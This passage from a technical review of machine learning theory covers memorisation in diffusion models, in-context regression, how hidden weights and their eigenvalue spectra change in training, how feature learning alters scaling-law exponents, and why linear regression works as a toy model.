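Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, added training time to the analysis. They trained U-Nets on P small photographs of faces, with P from 128 to 32,768. The generated images reached their best quality after about 100,000 steps, whatever the value of P. Memorisation began after roughly 300 steps per photograph, so with 1,024 photographs it began at around 300,000 steps. The delay was still proportional to P when every step used the whole dataset, so larger datasets do not delay memorisation simply because the network sees each photograph less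 often. In their random feature version of the problem, each time scale is one over an eigenvalue of the feature covariance, as in the first section.

Later work adds to this picture for networks in the lazy regime. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) shows that there can be a long period between good performance and memorisation when the training loss is almost zero, but the model generates neither realistic samples nor copies of its training data. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) covers any fixed number of noisy copies.

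In all of these results, the dependence comes from noisy copies of independent data points. Other work does not cover general dependence either. *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data* (2025) lets the variances of the inputs differ between examples but keeps the examples independent. *Asymptotics of Linear Regression with Linearly Dependent Data* (2024) allows time series, but its model is linear in the inputs. There appears to be no exact solution for a random feature model trained on a time series or on text, either at the end of training or during it. Zhang and colleagues also list the general case as an open problem.

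The ridge regression formula doesn't apply directly to random features, because it requires a single correlation table R for all the features, and the linear and nonlinear parts of each feature can require different ones. For example, if successive inputs are isotropic and have a correlation of 0.9, the linear part of each ReLU feature also has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, but the nonlinear part has a correlation of only about 0.78. Also, nobody has rigorously proved Gaussian equivalence for ridge regression on dependent examples, though Atanasov and colleagues expect it to hold.

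### Examples in a prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in their prompt, without any change to their weights. Theorists usually study this ability, called in-context learning, with regression problems. In Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan's *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), each prompt contains P inputs with their labels, followed by new inputs to label. The labels are a linear function of the inputs, with coefficients that change randomly from one prompt to the next. A simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has to work out the coefficients from the examples.

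The examples in a prompt share the same weights, which makes in-context learning possible, but their inputs are drawn independently from a Gaussian. Even in the most general version, where the covariance of the inputs also changes between prompts, the inputs within a prompt are independent once the covariance is known.

How much correlation between examples matters depends on the noise in the labels. For isotropic inputs without label noise, a very deep model trained this way leaves a fraction 1 − P/d of the target's variance unexplained when P is below d, because the examples don't span that fraction of the input directions. Correlated inputs span just as many directions unless some are exact linear combinations of others, so the unexplained fraction would be the same. With noisy labels, correlation could matter much more, as it does in the table above.

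Real prompts also contain dependencies that a table of correlations can't describe, such as a later sentence that refers back to an earlier one. Atanasov and colleagues say that most theories of in-context learning leave out the correlations in language to keep the math manageable, and suggest that their formulas could help include some of them.

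## How do the weights of trained networks change, and what do frozen weights miss?

In a random feature model, only the readout weights change during training. They can take an indirect path to their final values because they settle along the strong modes first. In the two-feature example from the first section, the second readout weight starts at its target value of zero, but rises to 0.34 by about t = 1.4 before falling back. The equations of Kramp and colleagues give the full path of the weights, averaged over datasets, for any number of modes.

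In a random feature model, the hidden weights stay at their random initial values. In an ordinary network, training changes them too, and how they change depends on the labels from the first step.

### One gradient step

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, worked out what that first step does. Their inputs are isotropic and Gaussian, and the label is a function of the input's position along a single direction β, plus noise. N, P and d grow in proportion. They take one gradient step on the hidden weights, freeze them again, and fit the readout weights by ridge regression on fresh examples. The model is otherwise an ordinary random feature model, so any difference between the two comes from that step.

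The network's output starts near zero, so the error on each example is about −y. If aᵢ is the starting readout weight of unit i, gradient descent pushes the hidden weights uᵢ along

aᵢ × average of y σ′(uᵢ·x) x

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The slope varies from example to example, but in high dimensions only its average matters much. Every unit therefore moves along nearly the same direction, the average of y times x, by an amount proportional to aᵢ. Ba and colleagues prove that whatever is left over is smaller by a factor of roughly 1/√P.

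That shared direction is an estimate of β. If there are four examples per input dimension and the linear part of the target makes up 80% of the label's variance, the cosine between the estimate and β is about 0.87. The cosine between a random hidden weight and β in 1,000 dimensions is typically 0.03.

How much this helps depends on the size of the step. After a small step, the new features always fit better than the old ones, as long as both the target and the activation have a linear part. But Gaussian equivalence still holds, so the model learns nothing about the nonlinear part of the target, and the benefit fades as the network gets wider.

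A step about √N times larger moves each hidden weight by roughly its own starting size. Some units then receive the input κ(β·x) plus a random part, where κ is a number of ordinary size. Averaging over many of these units removes the random part and leaves a nonlinear function of β·x, the same form as the target. If the activation and the target are both the error function (an S-shaped curve), the averaging flattens the curve by a factor of √3, and units with κ = √3 undo this exactly. The test error then falls in proportion to d/P. With fixed random features, or any kernel that treats all directions alike, the test error can't fall below the variance of the target's nonlinear part.

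Ba and colleagues prove this advantage only for certain pairs of activation and target, and in general it takes more than one gradient step. Fitting the readout on fresh examples also makes the problem easier than ordinary training. But the inputs in this experiment contain no information about β, so the hidden weights learned it from the labels. In the previous section, a strong input direction that lined up with the label gave random features a similar advantage, and Ba and colleagues point out that stretching the inputs and shifting the weights can produce the same effect.

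### A path that can be solved for both layers

Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, tracked the weights throughout training. They solved a two-layer linear network of any width exactly, but had to assume that all the inputs lie along one line. The square of the learning speed is the sum of a term that grows with the size of the target and the learning rates, and a term that depends on the inputs and the starting weights but not on the target.

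In the lazy regime, the network's output is divided by √N. The target's term is then about N times smaller than the other term, so the starting weights determine how fast the network learns. If the output is divided by N instead, the two terms are comparable and the features change.

When all inputs lie along one line, only one weight per hidden unit matters, so the N hidden weights and the N readout weights form two vectors that can be compared. In the lazy regime, these vectors stay almost perpendicular throughout training. In the feature learning regime, they usually turn towards each other, but can turn away from each other if the initial network's predictions are too large. When the vectors are poorly aligned, the readout uses little of what the hidden layer computes, so the network needs larger weights to produce the same output.

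Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Xu and Ziyin trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. Every version classified all the training images correctly, but those with larger starting weights ended with larger weights and did worse on the test images.

### What training does to the spectrum of the weights

Changes in the hidden weights also show up in the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix. At random initialization, these eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, which also describes the covariance of uncorrelated features. In a random feature model, they follow it throughout training because the hidden weights stay fixed.

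Adding a single direction to the weights, as one gradient step does, visibly changes their singular values only if the addition is strong enough. For example, a square random matrix can be scaled so that its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2. If an unrelated matrix that acts along a single direction with strength θ is added to it, no singular value leaves that range until θ exceeds 1. One then separates from the rest and sits at θ + 1/θ, so a strength of 3 gives an outlier at 3.33. Physicists call this the BBP transition.

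The directions a network learns in training depend partly on its random initial weights, because each gradient depends on the current weights. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, derived a version of the transition that accounts for this. When they trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, the bulk stayed where the random start had put it, and a few outliers grew out of it. The outliers evolved in nearly the same way at widths 256 and 2,048. So for this task, frozen random weights plus a few learned directions describe the trained weights well.

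When a task has many outputs, training can reshape the entire bulk. Lauditi and colleagues found this in image classifiers for ImageNet, which has many classes, and in GPT-style language models, which score every token in their vocabulary. The same happens in their toy model when the number of outputs grows with the width.

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, had already seen both patterns. Small or old networks had a random bulk of eigenvalues with a few outliers. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined, the eigenvalues were heavy-tailed, meaning they fell off gradually, roughly as a power law, with no gap between the large ones and the random ones. They sorted the spectra into five phases of training, from random-like to heavy-tailed, plus a sixth in which a few huge eigenvalues dominate and the rest of the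 weight matrix collapses. They treated the sixth as a sign of excessive regularisation.

### Do the weights learn the data's correlations?

Martin and Mahoney wrote that the weight matrices "learn" the correlations in the data (their quotation marks). Batterman and Woodward go further. Image datasets have power-law spectra, and the weights of networks trained on them start out random and become heavy-tailed. They conclude that the weights take on the statistics of the data, and add that the exponents agree. Others treat the idea as a premise. *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization* (2024), for example, says that a well-trained weight matrix is "assumed" to capture correlations among the data's features.

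One good reason to doubt the inference is that the same data can give very different spectra. Martin and Mahoney trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes from 500 down to 2. The fully connected layers kept a random-like spectrum with large batches and became heavy-tailed with small ones, while test accuracy improved. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) reports the same progression, again with the training images held fixed. With batches of 1,000, the first fully connected layer had a spectrum much like that of a random matrix. Smaller batches produced outliers, and still smaller ones changed the bulk. The learning rate in that experiment rose as the batch size fell, so either could have caused the change.

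The agreement between exponents is also weak evidence. According to *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026), the theory that grew out of Martin and Mahoney's work holds that the density of eigenvalues in an optimally trained layer falls as λ^(−2), whatever the training data, architecture or training procedure. Levi and Oz found that the k-th largest eigenvalue for images falls as k^(−b), with b between 1 and 1.5. The corresponding density falls as λ^(−(1+1/b)), which gives exponents between 2 and about 1.67, close to the theory's value. But if trained layers reach an exponent of 2 on any data, reaching it on images isn't a sign that they have copied the images.

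The natural control is to train on inputs that have no correlations to copy. Ba and colleagues in effect did this, and the hidden weights still acquired a strong structured direction. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) reports a related experiment on networks with two hidden layers, measuring how closely the matrix WᵀW matches one built from the gradients of the network's output with respect to the layer's inputs. The match was poor at the start and became close during training, both on isotropic Gaussian inputs and when the covariance eigenvalues fell as 1/(1+k) or 1/(1+k²). Heavy-tailed weight spectra don't seem to need structured inputs either. Lauditi and colleagues describe solvable two-layer networks whose final spectra range from a bulk with outliers to heavy tails, depending on the structure of the target and the amount of data.

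The first gradient step moves the hidden weights along the average of y times x, which is the correlation between labels and inputs. If the target is β·x and the inputs have covariance S, that average is Sβ, so the correlations among the inputs enter the weights only through their product with β. If the target depends equally on a direction with variance 10 and one with variance 1, the step is ten times as long along the first. A high-variance input direction that is uncorrelated with the label contributes nothing to this step.

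A spectrum couldn't answer the question in any case, because eigenvalues don't measure direction, so two layers with identical spectra can respond to completely different inputs. A better test would be to train the same network twice with identical settings, once on real images and once on isotropic inputs, and compare the directions as well as the eigenvalues. Batterman and Woodward don't report such a test.

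Heavy-tailed weight spectra do go along with good performance, and *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) tries to explain why, using a free energy (a statistical measure of model quality) computed from the trained weights. But structure in the weights can also be a bad sign. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) looked at networks that first memorise their training data, generalise only much later, and then lose their test accuracy if training goes on far longer still. Shuffling the entries of each weight table should leave an ordinary random bulk, but outliers remained at exactly the point where test accuracy collapsed, probably because a few individual weights had become enormous.

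The giant weights may not account for all of these outliers. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) counted about 38 at one checkpoint, and about 23 remained after the largest weights were set to zero.

### What frozen weights cost in scaling

In the CIFAR-5M experiment from the section on scaling, the loss of the linearised ResNets, whose features are frozen, fell with compute only as C^(−0.05), while ordinary ResNets improved much faster. The kernels of the ordinary networks kept changing throughout the 64 passes through the training data. Bordelon and colleagues concluded that a full explanation would need a theory of how the kernel evolves.

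Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) build a simple model of feature learning in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*. They start from the same student, whose N features are random mixtures of the teacher's features, and train the mixing coefficients along with the readout weights. A parameter γ sets how fast the coefficients train, and γ = 0 recovers the random feature model. The features can only become new combinations of the N initial features, because otherwise a student with a single feature could turn it into the target and fit it perfectly. Feature learning in this model therefore means strengthening some of the existing features.

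This is enough to change the exponents. The argument is short. Suppose the loss falls as t^(−χ), with χ unknown. The total squared size of the readout weights grows at a rate roughly proportional to the remaining loss. If χ is below 1, it therefore grows without limit, as t^(1−χ). Larger readout weights mean larger gradients for the mixing coefficients, so the features strengthen too, and every eigenvalue effectively gets multiplied by about t^(1−χ). The student learns mode k once λₖt^(2−χ) reaches about 1. Since λₖ falls as k^(−b), by time t it has learned about t^((2−χ)/b) modes, where a random feature model would have learned t^(1/b). The target's power in the modes that remain gives a loss of

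t^(−(2−χ)(a−1)/b)

This has to match t^(−χ), which fixes the exponent:

χ = 2(a−1)/(a+b−1)

The result holds only if χ is below 1, which requires a to be below b + 1, the condition for a hard task. On easier tasks the readout weights stop growing, and the features then strengthen by a limited factor, which lowers the loss but does not change the exponent.

The table gives the exponent r in the best achievable scaling of loss with compute, C^(−r).

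| Task | Frozen features | Trained features |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: a < b + 1 | (a−1)/(b+1) | 2(a−1)/(a+b+1) |
| Easy: b + 1 < a < 2b | (a−1)/a | (a−1)/a |
| Super-easy: a > 2b | 1 − 1/(2b) | 1 − 1/(2b) |

For the running example of a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, training the features raises the exponent for time from 0.40 to 0.57 and the exponent for compute from 0.22 to 0.27. Halving the loss then takes about 13 times the compute, compared with 23 times for frozen features. Trained features also learn more modes per step, so width becomes the bottleneck sooner, and the best width for a compute budget C grows as C^0.53 instead of C^0.44.

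The gain is largest for the hardest tasks, where the exponent for time nearly doubles. Bordelon and colleagues argue that most tasks on real data are hard in this sense. With the values measured for the linearised ResNet (b near 2.0, a near 1.15), the compute exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.07, so halving the loss takes about 15,000 times as much compute instead of about a million times as much.

Bordelon and colleagues tested whether a formula from a linear model also holds for deep nonlinear networks. They trained ReLU networks of depth 4 to fit functions on a circle, and set the difficulty of the task by choosing how fast the target's frequency components decay. The predicted exponent for training time was accurate on both hard and easy tasks. It also worked for networks trained on a million synthetic images of handwritten digits.

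On CIFAR-5M, the loss of the convolutional networks first followed the model's predicted power law, then began to fall faster. Strengthening the initial features can't reproduce this faster drop. The networks may be building features that no combination of the initial ones could produce, which the model rules out by construction. The model also uses squared loss and plain SGD, and most modern training uses neither.

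### Learning features and then losing them

Trained features can also get worse. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, used dynamical mean-field theory to follow a two-layer network through very long training. The inputs are isotropic, the label is a noisy function of one input direction, and both layers are trained. The number of examples P is a fixed multiple of Nd, so it grows with the size of the network. Their main case has three examples for every ten parameters.

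When the readout weights start at an ordinary size and the output is divided by N, learning and overfitting happen at very different times.

- At times of order 1, the hidden weights turn towards the label's direction. Training and test error fall together, and if the activation suits the target they reach the noise level, the lowest error any model could have.
- For a long stretch after that, the test error stays about the same while the readout weights slowly grow.
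- At times of order N, the network starts to fit the noise. The training error heads for zero and the test error climbs.

The delay comes from the size of the readout weights. Under a classical bound by Peter Bartlett, such a network's ability to fit pure noise is at most the average size of its readout weights times √(d/P). When P is proportional to Nd, this limit is the average size divided by √N, up to a constant. So the network can't memorise noise until its readout weights have grown to the order of √N, which takes a long time when N is large.

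As they get there, the hidden weights' overlap with the label's direction shrinks to about 1/√N, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose kernel doesn't depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. Early stopping keeps the readout of a random feature model from fitting noise in weak modes. When the hidden weights are trained, it also preserves the features they have learned.

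If the readout weights start at the order of √N, the network is lazy and skips most of this. It learns the best linear approximation to the target almost at once, while the hidden weights barely move. Later the hidden weights move a long way, but at right angles to the label's direction, so the test error doesn't change. Large changes in the hidden weights therefore don't prove that the network has learned features.

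These results rely on replacing the network's errors on the training examples with Gaussian processes with the same mean and covariance. Simulations of real two-layer networks with 200 input dimensions agreed well with the predictions. Montanari and Urbani also proved, without the approximation, that overfitting can't begin before a time of order N^(1/4) when training starts from the ordinary initialization.

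Montanari and Urbani find that larger networks overfit later, but Yang and colleagues found that larger language models overfitted after fewer passes through a fixed corpus. The findings are compatible because Montanari and Urbani give larger networks more data.

### Why linear regression might work anyway

Given all this, it's a little surprising that theories with frozen features work as well as they do. In *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, Vaintrob notes that linear regression gives good models of double descent and of scaling, at least for fairly shallow networks. He suggests this may be because learning breaks up into many small regressions, but calls the post a "hot take" and claims no confidence in this explanation.

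The argument needs four things to be true, at least some of the time:

1. The network's internal workings split into many features, each living in its own low-dimensional space.
2. Within each of these spaces, the data is fairly smooth.
3. Over a small enough region, the function that the network has to learn is close to linear.
4. A typical weight update affects only a small cluster of similar inputs, such as the update that teaches a language model to follow "Barack" with "Obama".

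If so, each update solves a small linear regression problem, in which the inputs fill a low-dimensional, nearly flat patch and the answer is nearly a linear function of position. The network would then resemble a collection of regressions at different levels of detail, and one would expect it to behave broadly as they do without having the same exponents as any single one.

The fourth assumption looks the weakest. The first gradient step in Ba and colleagues' network is far from local, since it moves every hidden unit along one direction that all the examples determine together. The outliers in Lauditi and colleagues' ResNets are also directions that a whole layer shares. Vaintrob allows for broader kinds of learning alongside the local kind, which is sensible but makes the idea harder to refute. The argument also takes the low-dimensional feature spaces as given, and a network with frozen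 weights can't find them.

The idea is testable, though. One could update a network on a single example and count how many other examples' outputs change noticeably. If the count is usually small, and the affected inputs resemble the one used for the update, that would support the fourth assumption. One could also check whether the error on a cluster of similar inputs from a real task follows the curve that regression predicts from the cluster's own covariance. Vaintrob suggests a test like this based on work by Ari Brill, which models data as a fractal (a hierarchy of smooth but noisy features) and derives scaling laws from the fractal's shape. Finding similar scaling in parts of a real machine learning problem would support the idea.
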